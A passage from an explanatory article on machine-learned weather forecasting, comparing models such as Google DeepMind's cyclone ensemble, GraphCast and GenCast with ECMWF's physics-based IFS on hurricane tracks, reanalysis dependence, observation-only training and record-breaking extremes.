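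*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives average errors for the 2025 Atlantic season. Distances here are converted from nautical miles, and a knot is about half a metre per second.

| Forecast | Track error, 1 day | Track error, 3 days | Track error, 5 days | Wind error, 3 days | Wind error, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (learned, ensemble mean) | 49 km | 123 km | 321 km | 14.6 kt | 21.9 kt |
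| Official forecast (human) | 58 km | 151 km | 312 km | 14.6 kt | 20.4 kt |
| IFS (physics-based, global) | 70 km | 190 km | 323 km | 29.6 kt | 35.3 kt |
| GFS (NOAA, physics-based, global) | 85 km | 238 km | 671 km | 25.8 kt | 32.2 kt |
| HAFS-A (NOAA, physics-based, regional) | 84 km | 198 km | 334 km | 16.2 kt | 21.8 kt |

At three days, the learned model's track error was about a third smaller than the IFS's and about half the GFS's. At five days, its lead over the IFS had almost disappeared in the Atlantic but remained in the eastern Pacific, where its error was 162 km, against 252 km for the IFS and 207 km for the official forecast. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. Many of these cover the same storm a few hours apart, so the difference between the two oceans may be due to chance.

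Part of the learned model's advantage comes from averaging. Its entry is the mean of an ensemble, in which the errors of individual runs partly cancel, while the IFS and GFS entries are single runs. The mean of NOAA's physics-based ensemble had a three-day error of 186 km, about a fifth less than the single GFS run but still well above the learned model's 123 km.

The comparison with human forecasters is harder to interpret, because they could see the learned model's output when making their own forecasts. They also accept some loss of accuracy to keep their forecasts steady from one update to the next, since people plan evacuations around them. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell shifted erratically at first, though they ended up with by far the lowest track errors.

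The IFS is a poor benchmark for forecasts of wind strength. Its three-day error of 29.6 knots is barely better than the 31.0 knots of the centre's simple statistical baseline, which uses only the storm's recent behaviour and that of past storms. A better benchmark is a regional model like HAFS, which simulates the area around the storm on a fine grid. In the Atlantic, Google DeepMind's model was slightly better than HAFS-A at three days and level with it at five. In the eastern Pacific, HAFS-A was clearly better at five days, with an error of 12.0 knots against 16.7.

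Even a draw with HAFS is surprising, because the learned model's grid points are about 28 km apart, too far to resolve the violent core of a hurricane. WeatherNext Cyclones gets round this by predicting each storm's position, top wind speed and size directly. It learned to do this from records of nearly 5,000 past storms, which its developers added to its training. Alet and colleagues found that training on these records made the predicted tracks slightly better from about the fifth day onwards. Forecasts of strength improved because they used the direct prediction instead of a number computed from the wind and pressure maps. So the network seems to have learned which large-scale patterns go with strong storms, without simulating the core that makes them strong. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls it an open research question how the model can be so accurate at this resolution.

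ECMWF's learned model had no such training. In 2025 it predicted tracks better than the IFS, but its forecasts of strength were worse than simple climatology, according to Lowry. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent tendency in AI weather models to underestimate storm strength. The paper's correction cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms, but so far it applies only to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

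The lead on tracks held up in 2026. Up to 6 September, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, Google DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days, and its strength forecasts were roughly as good as the official ones. A weighted blend of several models, which corrects each for its usual biases, did best on strength. These figures exclude both ECMWF's physics-based model and its learned one. No Atlantic storm had become a hurricane by 6 September. The first to do so, Isaias, struck the Florida Panhandle in early October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted it would head towards Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's predicted the right stretch of coast from the start.

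### What a forecast costs

Learned models' biggest advantage by far is in speed and energy use. The largest estimates come from NVIDIA, which says its FourCastNet may be up to 45,000 times faster than the IFS and use 12,000 times less energy. Eos calls the comparisons behind these figures imperfect, and ECMWF's estimate of a thousandfold energy saving is probably more reliable.

Training GraphCast took as much computing as making more than a million forecasts. It was trained for four weeks on 32 TPUs, or roughly 1.3 million TPU-minutes, while a ten-day forecast takes less than one TPU-minute. A centre that ran it four times a day would need almost 900 years to use as much computing as Google DeepMind used for training. With 1,000 runs each time, it would take less than a year. These figures leave out trial versions of the network, the production of the ERA5 data it was trained on, and the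 decades of work that went into the IFS.

Learned models take little compute to run, which makes larger ensembles possible, and larger ensembles contain rarer events. In 2023 Chantry and colleagues imagined 500 runs in place of the usual 50. By the 2026 hurricane season Google DeepMind was making 1,000 for each cyclone, on a few hundred TPUs. If a storm has a 1 in 200 chance of intensifying explosively, an ensemble of 50 has about a 22% chance of containing at least one run in which it does, while an ensemble of 1,000 will contain about five. The larger ensemble helps only if the model gives the rare event close to its true probability, which adding runs does not ensure.

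### Were the comparisons fair?

Nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere, so most comparisons treat an analysis as the truth, and the choice of analysis can decide which model wins. ERA5 estimates each moment from a 12-hour window of observations. For a forecast starting at midnight UTC, that window includes measurements made up to nine hours later, which no forecaster could have had at the time. ECMWF's operational analysis, in the version that Alet and colleagues used, takes observations from within three hours of the start. Early tests started learned models from ERA5 and physics-based models from the operational analysis, so the learned models could begin with a more accurate estimate of the weather. Many tests also scored the learned models against ERA5, the data they had trained to reproduce.

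This objection is now much weaker. Pangu-Weather performed about as well as the IFS when ECMWF started both from the same analysis, and the 2026 scorecard checks forecasts against the operational analysis. The IFS produces that analysis, so using it should favor the IFS if it favors any model, although WeatherNext Cyclones had also trained on it. Weather station readings would be a more neutral test, and learned models can do less well against them. Dahl and colleagues, another team in the review by Messori and colleagues, compared wind forecasts with station readings in California. The learned models were about as good as the IFS and the GFS, but clearly worse than West-WRF, a physics-based regional model with a finer grid.

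Some of the early networks scored well partly because squared error rewards a blurred forecast. Good scores can therefore hide errors, as they do for atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring much of the US West Coast its rain. Learned models beat physics-based ones at predicting the flow of moisture point by point, but Swenson and colleagues found that the rivers in these models' forecasts are too small, too weak and too smooth. Davis and colleagues tested five learned models on the West Coast, and HRES was better than all of them at detecting rivers in the first four days. Microsoft's Aurora was the worst at detection despite its strong point-by-point scores. The comparison may be a little unfair to the learned models, because researchers designed many of the detection programs for the output of physics-based models.

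So some of GraphCast's 90% probably reflects the scoring method more than the quality of the forecasts. The later learned ensembles' results don't have this problem, because CRPS doesn't reward blurring and the IFS ensemble is also scored on a full set of forecasts.

Alet and colleagues compared the two ensembles after averaging the IFS output onto the learned model's coarser grid. Since June 2023 the IFS ensemble has had about six grid points for each one in the learned model, so the comparison left out any finer detail that the IFS predicted correctly. This hardly matters for the broad pattern of highs and lows, but it does matter for the wind in a mountain valley.

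The scorecard covers temperature, wind, humidity, pressure and geopotential, but not rain, which many people check forecasts for. It also leaves out vertical motion and uses only eight heights, because the public archive of IFS ensemble forecasts holds no more.

The hurricane comparisons count only the cases in which every model predicted a storm and a storm existed. A referee in the *Peer Review File* (2026) for the *Nature* paper objected that this favours cautious systems, which miss many storms but forecast a few very well, and asked for each system's hit rate. But the same referee had separately checked Google DeepMind's live forecasts and found them better than existing models at predicting the chances of high winds and rapid strengthening.

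These objections shrink the early victories considerably, but the recent ones much less. A 26-hour lead is hard to explain by the choice of truth or the averaging of grids. But that lead applies only to forecasts at a scale of about 28 km, and to the variables on the scorecard.

### What weather centres still run physics-based models for

Some forecasts have no operational learned replacement yet. ECMWF's learned forecasts of waves, sea ice and the ocean surface were still prototypes in October 2026 (ECMWF, *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS*, 2026). Its learned forecasts of dust, other aerosols and reactive gases were also experimental (ECMWF, 2026). The AIFS has developed quickly, so these gaps may not last long.

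Regional models such as HAFS and West-WRF are still useful for their fine detail. Physics-based models also help forecasters who have a better model, because different kinds of model make different mistakes. The National Hurricane Center's corrected blend, HCCA, had a five-day track error of 301 km in the Atlantic in 2025, smaller than that of Google DeepMind's model, the IFS or the official forecast. Li and Du, also in the review by Messori and colleagues, give an example from the South China Sea. Pangu-Weather underestimated the strong low-level winds there and ECMWF's model overestimated them, so combining the two could offset their errors.

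Forecasting centres depend on physics most heavily before the forecast begins. ECMWF still produces its analysis with 4D-Var, as ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains, although it has begun real-time trials of a network that uses only observations. It is also making a reanalysis, ERA6, to replace ERA5. ERA6 will cover more than 75 years, and the first part should appear in late 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026). Developers of learned models will presumably train their next networks on it.

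## How much of the physics-based model is still inside the learned ones?

Almost every learned weather model that has beaten the IFS depends on it in two ways, although none contains its code. The model is trained on reanalyses or analyses, which ECMWF makes by running the IFS, and it starts each forecast from another analysis. Since 2024, a few teams have tried to remove one or both dependencies, with partial success.

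### How ECMWF made ERA5

ECMWF produced ERA5 in windows of 12 hours, two for each day since 1940. For each window, its data assimilation technique, 4D-Var, looks for the starting state that gives the lowest value of a *cost function*, which in its textbook form is

J(x) = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ Σ_i (y_i − H_i(M_i(x)))ᵀ R_i⁻¹ (y_i − H_i(M_i(x)))

Here x is a candidate for the state of the atmosphere at the start of the window, a list of hundreds of millions of numbers. The first half of the formula, the *background term*, measures how far x lies from x_b, the state predicted by a short IFS forecast from the previous window. The matrix B describes how large meteorologists expect the errors in x_b to be and which errors tend to occur together. The same departure from x_b increases the term more where the forecast is usually good than where it is usually poor.

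The second half is the *observation term*. For each time i in the window, M_i runs the IFS forward from x to that time, and H_i calculates what the instruments would have measured if that forecast were correct. For a satellite, this is the radiation the atmosphere would send into space. The program compares these values with the observations, y_i. R_i describes the errors expected in the observations, so a mismatch with an accurate instrument counts more than the same mismatch with an inaccurate one. The version used for ERA5 also estimates the instruments' biases, according to ECMWF.

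To find the minimum, 4D-Var runs the forecast through the window and records the mismatches. It then works backwards through a linearised version of the model to calculate how each number in the state x should change to reduce J, makes the change and repeats. Training a neural network involves the same kind of backward calculation, but it adjusts the model and keeps the states fixed.

B determines how much weight the IFS's first guess receives, as Hersbach, Bell and colleagues (2020) note in *The ERA5 Global Reanalysis*. Suppose the short forecast gives 10 °C at some place, with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer there reads 13 °C, with a typical error of 0.5 °C. The cost function becomes

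½ (x − 10)² / 1² + ½ (x − 13)² / 0.5²

which is smallest at x = 12.4. The thermometer gets four times the weight of the forecast because its typical error is half as large.

Suppose a second place 100 km away has no thermometer. If the forecast's errors at the two places are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, 4D-Var raises the temperature there by half as much, or 1.2 °C. If the errors are uncorrelated, 4D-Var leaves the forecast temperature there unchanged.

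### The values that no instrument measured

Most of ERA5 is like the second place. ECMWF used about 96 billion observations for 1979 to 2019, or roughly 3 million per window. GraphCast uses 236 million numbers to describe a single moment. Neighbouring values resemble each other, so the shortage is less severe than these figures suggest, but something still has to connect the few measured values to the many unmeasured ones.

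The IFS makes that connection by supplying x_b and M_i, and ECMWF estimates B largely from ensembles of IFS runs. M_i also lets an observation of one variable correct another. For example, if satellites show a band of moist air further east than predicted, the program can reduce the mismatch by strengthening the wind that carries the moisture. *Learning from nature* (Lean, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) describes how the physical relationships that fill the gaps become part of the data, from which the networks then learn them.

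Some variables in ERA5 come almost entirely from the IFS. Rainfall totals, for example, are taken from short IFS forecasts, according to ECMWF's documentation, so a network trained on them learns largely from the IFS's cloud and convection schemes. The IFS also contributes more to ERA5 in the decades before satellites, when observations were scarcer, and WeatherNext 3 trains on ERA5 data going back to 1959.

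ERA6 will keep this method but use a much newer version of the IFS, reduce the grid spacing from 31 km to 14 km, and add an ocean model, according to ECMWF. It will also use machine learning to correct biases within 4D-Var, so reanalysis will start to depend on machine learning, just as learned weather models already depend on reanalysis.

### How a student can beat its teacher

GraphCast forecasts better than the IFS, even though it learned from data that the IFS helped to make. This is possible because observations correct the reanalysis every 12 hours, whereas a ten-day forecast runs without correction once it has started.

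Suppose the real temperature in some region stays constant, but a fault in the IFS cools the air by 0.1 °C every 12 hours, and observations remove half of the error in each 12-hour window. The analysis then settles at 0.1 °C below the truth, because the short forecast takes it to 0.2 °C below and the observations bring it back to 0.1 °C. In a ten-day IFS forecast from that analysis, the fault cools the air 20 times without correction, so the forecast ends up 2.1 °C too cold.

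In the sequence of analyses, however, the temperature never changes. A network trained on them correctly learns to predict no change, so its ten-day forecast is still only 0.1 °C too cold. It has inherited the constant error in the analyses but not the drift of the IFS, because the analyses combine the IFS with observations and so contain information that the IFS alone lacks.

In the same example, the network should fail to improve on the IFS if no observation ever corrected the temperature, directly or through its links with other variables. The reanalysis would then contain the IFS's own behaviour, and the network would learn to copy it. Rasp and colleagues report that analyses have known biases in rainfall and surface temperature, and that networks trained only on analyses inherit them. This is one reason WeatherNext 3 is also trained on satellite rainfall estimates and weather station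 readings.

A network also has the advantage that training adjusts all its weights at once, whereas tuning changes only a few of the IFS's parameters. Lam and colleagues point out that conventional NWP cannot directly use past weather to improve the model.

### The starting state

Even a learned model that has corrected the IFS's drift usually needs an analysis before it can forecast. In April 2026 the operational AIFS still had "a hard dependency on 4D-Var", according to *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026). The same holds for almost all learned models, according to *HealDA* (Gupta and Brenowitz, 2026), which presents a neural network that produces an analysis directly from observations.

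WeatherNext 3 goes further than most operational systems in using observations directly, but it still relies on ECMWF's analyses. To make a forecast at 14:00 UTC, it takes in satellite images up to 13:00. The latest analysis available then describes the atmosphere at 06:00, but the network needs a full state for 08:00, so the program supplies the IFS's two-hour forecast as part of the starting point.

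The link to the physics-based model also affects training. After ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026, Rasp and colleagues trained the production model on data up to the end of June. They included almost four months of experimental output from the new IFS version to give the network as many examples of it as possible.

A part of the network trained on station readings developed strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. To correct this, the team added temperatures and dewpoints from ERA5 or the IFS at 2,000 random locations for every hour of training data. This greatly reduced the biases without making forecasts worse for real stations held out of training.

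The starting state may now be the more important of the two dependences. Boucher and colleagues cite an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that a better model could extend useful forecasts by one to two days, and better starting states by four to five. WeatherNext Cyclones has already gained 26 hours on the IFS ensemble. If Craig's estimate is roughly right, learned models have already achieved much of the improvement possible from a better model, and most of what remains would come from better starting states, which 4D-Var still produces.

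### Aardvark Weather: free of the IFS once trained

*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) introduced Aardvark Weather, a set of neural networks that turns observations into forecasts without any NWP output. The first network, the encoder, estimates the state of the atmosphere from measurements by satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons. Unlike 4D-Var, it doesn't use a previous forecast. A second network steps this state forward a day at a time, and a third produces forecasts for individual stations. A full forecast takes about one second on four graphics processors, compared with about 1,000 node-hours for the assimilation and forecast behind HRES.

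Aardvark uses only about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems, and works on a coarse grid with points 1.5 degrees apart, or about 170 km at the equator. In tests on data from 2018, it matched or beat the American GFS at most lead times on seven of eight main variables, the exception being geopotential at 500 hPa. Its temperature forecasts for US stations were as accurate as those of the National Weather Service, which combine many models with the judgement of human forecasters.

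Aardvark compares less well with HRES, and the published results are weaker than the preprint's. In the preprint, Vaughan, Markou and colleagues (2024) reported that Aardvark overtook HRES on several variables between the fifth and the eighth day. For the published version, they averaged the HRES forecasts more carefully onto Aardvark's grid, to avoid giving Aardvark an unfair advantage, and reported that Aardvark "approached the performance of HRES" on most variables.

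Aardvark makes forecasts without the IFS, but it also learned largely from ERA5, which was produced using the IFS. Many instruments have short records, so Allen and colleagues first trained the encoder to reproduce ERA5 from raw observations, and trained the second network to predict a later ERA5 state from an earlier one. They also scored the global forecasts against ERA5, which may favour a system trained to reproduce it, so the station forecasts are a more independent test.

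New satellites are a problem for this approach because a new instrument has no past measurements to train on. With 4D-Var, scientists can write an H for the instrument from its known physics. Allen and colleagues suggest training on simulated measurements, which would bring back some explicit modelling.

### GraphDOP: learning from observations alone

ECMWF has tried to remove reanalysis from training too. *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* (McNally and colleagues, 2024) proposed the idea and tested it on forecasts 12 hours ahead. *GraphDOP* (Alexe, Boucher and colleagues, 2024) extended it to the medium range.

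GraphDOP takes the observations from one 12-hour window and predicts those in the next, including the raw radiation that satellites will measure. The loss is the squared error of these predictions, weighted by instrument, so training doesn't need a complete map of the atmosphere as its target. The team trained it on observations from 2004 to 2021. To make these predictions, the network has to represent the current weather in some form, which its designers don't specify.

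Once trained, GraphDOP can forecast a variable at any location, including places where nobody has measured it. Balloons and aircraft provide few measurements of high-altitude wind over the Pacific, but GraphDOP's forecasts show realistic jet streams there that compare well with ERA5. It seems to have learned from satellite data how radiation relates to wind, and to have filled the gap by itself. Filling such gaps is the main thing the IFS does for ERA5.

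The first version of GraphDOP was clearly weaker than the IFS overall. In the winter of 2022–23, its one-day forecasts of two-metre temperature had errors 15% smaller than the IFS's, but GraphDOP used about five more hours of observations. The IFS forecasts were also uncorrected, and routine statistical correction can reduce their errors at weather stations by 10–15%. For most variables, GraphDOP beat a climatological average only up to about the fifth day. It predicted the general path of Hurricane Ian but moved the storm much too slowly.

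By June 2025, ECMWF's observation-only forecasts for the upper air were still one to two days behind, according to an ECMWF presentation (2025). The following winter, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues reported in *AI-DOP* how forecasts for June 2022 compared with observations. Above the surface and outside the tropics, GraphDOP and the IFS were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, and the IFS was more accurate after that.

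Near the surface, GraphDOP did better than the IFS. Its two-metre temperature error started at 1.8 °C, against 2.4 °C for the IFS, and the two became equal on the fourth day. Its ten-metre wind forecasts were better for all ten days. These results come from a single summer month, and GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter. The IFS also ran at GraphDOP's coarser resolution in this comparison. Because GraphDOP trains on squared error, blurring may explain some of its advantage in wind at longer range.

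### AI-DOP in real time

In November 2026 ECMWF announced that a prototype of this approach, which it calls AI-DOP (for direct observation prediction), was running in real time. The current network is a version of AIFS that ECMWF trained only on observations, after placing them on a grid. It processes the latest 30 hours of measurements in five steps to build a starting state, then forecasts from there. ECMWF runs two versions every day, with grid spacings of about 100 km and 30 km.

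Forecasting in real time is harder than testing on past cases, because observations arrive late, contain errors or stop when an instrument fails. The benefit is that AI-DOP can deliver a forecast within minutes of the latest observations, and could in principle do so every half hour.

Neither system is completely free of NWP. GraphDOP's developers used ERA5 to remove gross outliers from some of the training observations, a step they expected to drop later. They also prepared satellite data with and without 4D-Var's bias corrections.

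The other trace comes from *atmospheric motion vectors*, which are winds that meteorologists infer by tracking clouds across successive satellite images. To use these winds, they need each cloud's height, which they typically estimate with the help of an NWP forecast. GraphDOP's developers left these winds out for that reason, but AI-DOP uses them. These dependences are small compared with training on ERA5, and ECMWF could probably remove them.

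AI-DOP may eventually produce reanalyses too. ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* describes how an observation-trained version of AIFS reconstructed the weather from 1981 to 2022 without using ERA5 as a target. Once the network was trained, the reconstruction took one working day. ECMWF tested it against observations that neither the network nor ERA5 had used. At the same resolution, its upper-level winds were almost as accurate as ERA5's, and some of its surface variables were less accurate than ERA5's but more accurate than those of ERA-Interim, ERA5's predecessor.

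The new reanalysis has a grid spacing of 112 km, makes hurricanes too weak and is too humid in some very dry parts of the atmosphere. ECMWF presents it as a complement to ERA5 and ERA6, and expects those two to keep supplying the training data for leading learned models.

### An ingredient or a scaffold?

One reading of this history is that the learned models are a compressed and corrected version of an explicit model, and could not have been built without it. Boucher and colleagues observe that nine networks built on ERA5 have about the same skill despite quite different designs. This suggests that their success owes more to their shared data than to their designs, although similar starting states would also make their scores more alike. WeatherNext 3's trouble in the Andes also supports this reading, because its developers went back to the physics-based model for more data when they ran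 out of real measurements.

On the other reading, the explicit model was useful for building the learned ones but can now be removed. GraphDOP supports this, since it learned to forecast from measurements alone and filled the gaps between them without using the equations. The explicit model may even have begun to limit learned models. According to Boucher and colleagues, ERA5's 4D-Var uses less than 5% of the available observations, so a network trained only on ERA5 misses any additional information in the rest.

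The evidence so far favours the scaffold reading for surface weather over the next few days, but not yet for the upper air beyond the first day or two, where the learned models' lead over the IFS is best documented. The models that hold that lead all trained on analyses or reanalyses and started their forecasts from an analysis. Their results show that learning beats the IFS's equations at stepping the weather forward, given data that those equations helped to make. The sceptic's argument against explicit world models depends on a broader result, that learning beats explicit modelling outright.

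ECMWF wrote in 2025 that a forecasting system based entirely on machine learning was likely in the future. But it left open whether the observation-based systems of the time were at the same stage as Keisler's network in early 2022, which was promising and soon surpassed, or whether machine learning would fail to overtake physics-based data assimilation. GraphDOP has since caught up with the IFS for roughly the first day, but after that its errors still grow faster than the IFS's.

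## Do learned models hold up in weather they have never seen?

A learned model is trained on a few decades of past weather, and nothing in the method ensures sensible forecasts outside that range. A review by Messori and colleagues describes an early warning from 2019. Scher and Messori trained a neural network on a toy system of three equations that is chaotic, like the weather. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when the training data covered every state the system passes through, but when they left some states out, it did very badly in those states.

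Weather can be new to a learned model in several ways. A temperature can break the record in London but be ordinary in Madrid. A hurricane can be stronger than any in the training data, including those from other oceans. Or the climate can change, so that even an average day is warmer than it used to be. A safety guarantee would matter most in these conditions.

### FourCastNet without the strong hurricanes

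Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained a version of NVIDIA's FourCastNet without strong tropical cyclones. They removed every moment from its 1979–2015 ERA5 training data when sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centre, so this removed nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above, on a scale that ends at 5. It also removed a quarter of the data. To check whether the smaller training set could explain any failure, they trained another version with a random quarter of the data missing but all the strong storms left in. Two further versions lacked the strong storms of only one ocean, the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained each of these versions, and one with the full data, five times from different random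 weights.

The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day. The versions trained with strong storms predicted this strengthening fairly well, though about a day late, and in nearly all their runs the pressure fell below 970 hPa, which is roughly Category 5 in ERA5. In every run of the versions trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then strengthened slowly, and its pressure never fell below 980 hPa in five days.

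The other storms followed the same pattern. If the forecast began while a storm was still weak, the strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the edge of the training data. The network predicted weakening if the storm had already passed that point when the forecast began. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the forecast had become unstable and was about to break down.

The network trained without strong storms was still about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker storms and on the tracks of strong ones, so the usual scores would not have revealed the fault. Its forecasts would not have revealed it either, because they showed a plausible moderate hurricane when a devastating one was coming. The University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* points out that underestimating a storm is more dangerous than overestimating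 it, since a false alarm leads to an unnecessary evacuation, while a missed Category 5 storm does far more harm.

The versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better. They forecast that all the test storms there would strengthen, many to pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without that ocean's strong storms did about as well as the one trained on everything. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the network's inputs indicate the region.

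The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many mid-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the network forecast strong tropical cyclones. Mid-latitude storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. The network seems to have needed examples of strong tropical cyclones, though these could come from another region.

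This is the cleanest experiment on the subject because the researchers controlled what the training data contained. However, it tested only one network, an early one that makes a single forecast, and Sun and colleagues could only speculate that others would behave the same way. The deletion was also severe, since the network had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5 storms with no examples in between, whereas a real record may only slightly exceed the old one.

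### Physics ahead on real records

In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested forecasts of real record-breaking weather in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and counted any later value beyond these limits as a record. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, since one heatwave can break the record in many neighbouring cells.

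Over the whole of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi (a Chinese learned model) forecast temperature better than ECMWF's HRES at most lead times, and all the learned models forecast wind better. For record-breaking events alone, HRES beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly every lead time, with its largest advantage in the first few days of the forecast. The results for 2018 were similar.

The learned models predicted too few records, and those they did predict were too mild. The underestimate grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues thought this suggested that the forecasts had an implicit ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. They argued that the networks essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, while the equations in HRES have no such limit. They expected learned ensembles to have the same difficulty because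 these train on the same data.

### Why a perfect forecast falls short on record days

A growing shortfall can also appear without any ceiling. Suppose that a day's temperature, measured as a departure from normal, is

x = m + e

Here m is the part that a forecaster can work out from today's analysis, and e is the part that chaos makes unpredictable. Suppose m and e are independent and both standard normal (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The best possible forecast of the mean is then m, which is right on average over all days.

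Now look only at days when the temperature turned out to be x. Since m and e have the same distribution, neither is likelier to have supplied more of the total, so each supplied x/2 on average. The forecast for those days therefore averages x/2:

| Observed temperature, x | Average forecast | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |

The shortfall grows linearly, even though the forecaster has made no mistake and nothing limits m. On most extreme days, the unpredictable part also happened to be large, which no forecaster could have known. Learned models trained on squared error are trained to predict this mean, so they should fall short on record days in the same way.

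Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for any distribution, a perfect forecast of the mean is too low on average for outcomes above a threshold, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall. The proof applies to one forecast situation at a time, so a graph that pools many places and dates, like those of Zhang and colleagues, need not follow it exactly.

The effect disappears if researchers choose the days by the forecast instead of the outcome. On days when the perfect forecast is 3, the temperature averages 3. Zhang and colleagues ran this check on cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast forecast a record. HRES still had smaller errors.

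Selection accounts for the main evidence for a ceiling, but it can't explain why HRES fell short by less than the learned models. HRES is a single run, so a perfect version of it would predict m + e′, where e′ is a random number independent of the real e. On days when the outcome is x, this forecast also averages x/2.

For temperature, much of the explanation lies in the choice of truth. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis (strictly, the first field of each HRES forecast), so that each had its own reference. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all of them against each reference in turn, on a coarser grid. These are the typical errors, in °C, of two-day forecasts for the heat records that ERA5 shows in 2020:

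| Forecast | Scored against ERA5 | Scored against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES comes last in one column and first in the other, although the forecasts and events are the same in both. The reversal remained in cases where both HRES and a learned model had forecast a heat record. In their one comparison with a common reference, Zhang and colleagues had used the operational analysis, which favours HRES.

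On observed wind records, by contrast, HRES had smaller errors than all three learned models, regardless of which reference was used to define the records and which was used to measure the errors. This may be partly because GraphCast tends to underestimate wind speed even in ordinary weather.

### Learned ensembles on record heat

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two learned models that forecast a range of outcomes, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with the IFS ensemble. The comparison covered land in 2022, with forecasts up to five days ahead. Like Zhang and colleagues, they defined heat records against 1979–2017, but they did so separately for each hour of the day.

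They also included a version of the IFS ensemble after statistical *post-processing*, because most forecasting centres correct their raw forecasts before issuing them. The method replaces the ensemble with a bell curve whose mean and variance are

mean = a + b · (ensemble mean) + seasonal term

variance = c + d · (ensemble variance)

For each grid cell and lead time, they fitted these few numbers to IFS forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The results for heat records were:

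| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score over the raw IFS, 3 days ahead | Records observed for each one predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, raw | 39–45% | n/a | 1.48 |
| IFS, post-processed | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| GenCast, operational | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). The last column is the number of records divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities, so 1 is ideal.

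Post-processing the IFS ensemble removes its difference from WeatherNext 2 in missed records. So the raw ensemble missed so many largely because its forecasts were too cool and their spread too narrow, which a few fitted parameters can correct. But the correction gives records too much probability. On the Brier score, which also penalizes false alarms, it closes a little over half of the gap to WeatherNext 2. Forecasting centres use more elaborate post-processing, which might close more of the gap.

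On one day of the July 2022 heatwave, the raw IFS ensemble underestimated the temperature in London. Four and a half days ahead, all the models gave similar forecasts for the city. As the day approached, the IFS runs converged on a temperature that was too low, and at both 36 and 12 hours ahead, every run was below the observed temperature. The learned ensembles still gave that temperature a substantial probability. In Brussels, the learned ensembles at first forecast too much heat but later corrected this.

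These figures use the operational analysis as the truth, and again the results depend on that choice. ERA5 shows 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the operational analysis shows 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost much of their lead, and the raw IFS had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Both learned ensembles had trained on operational analyses. By contrast, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the IFS for 2020 when scored against ERA5, but came last when scored against the operational analysis.

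Readings from 5,778 weather stations provide a more independent check, and the learned ensembles had a smaller advantage there. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at 3.5 days. The two learned ensembles missed 50–52% of station records altogether, compared with 62–63% for the raw IFS. A thermometer measures one spot, which can be hotter than the average of its grid cell, so all the ensembles miss more records at stations.

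Wessel and colleagues regard the earlier comparison with HRES as unfair because a single run and a forecast of the mean estimate different things. In their data, HRES predicted higher temperatures than the IFS ensemble mean for more than 80% of heat records. A randomly chosen ensemble member should do so only about half the time, so HRES must also differ from the ensemble in some other way. One reason may be that the ensemble ran on a coarser grid than HRES until 2023.

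### Heat, cold and wind far beyond the record

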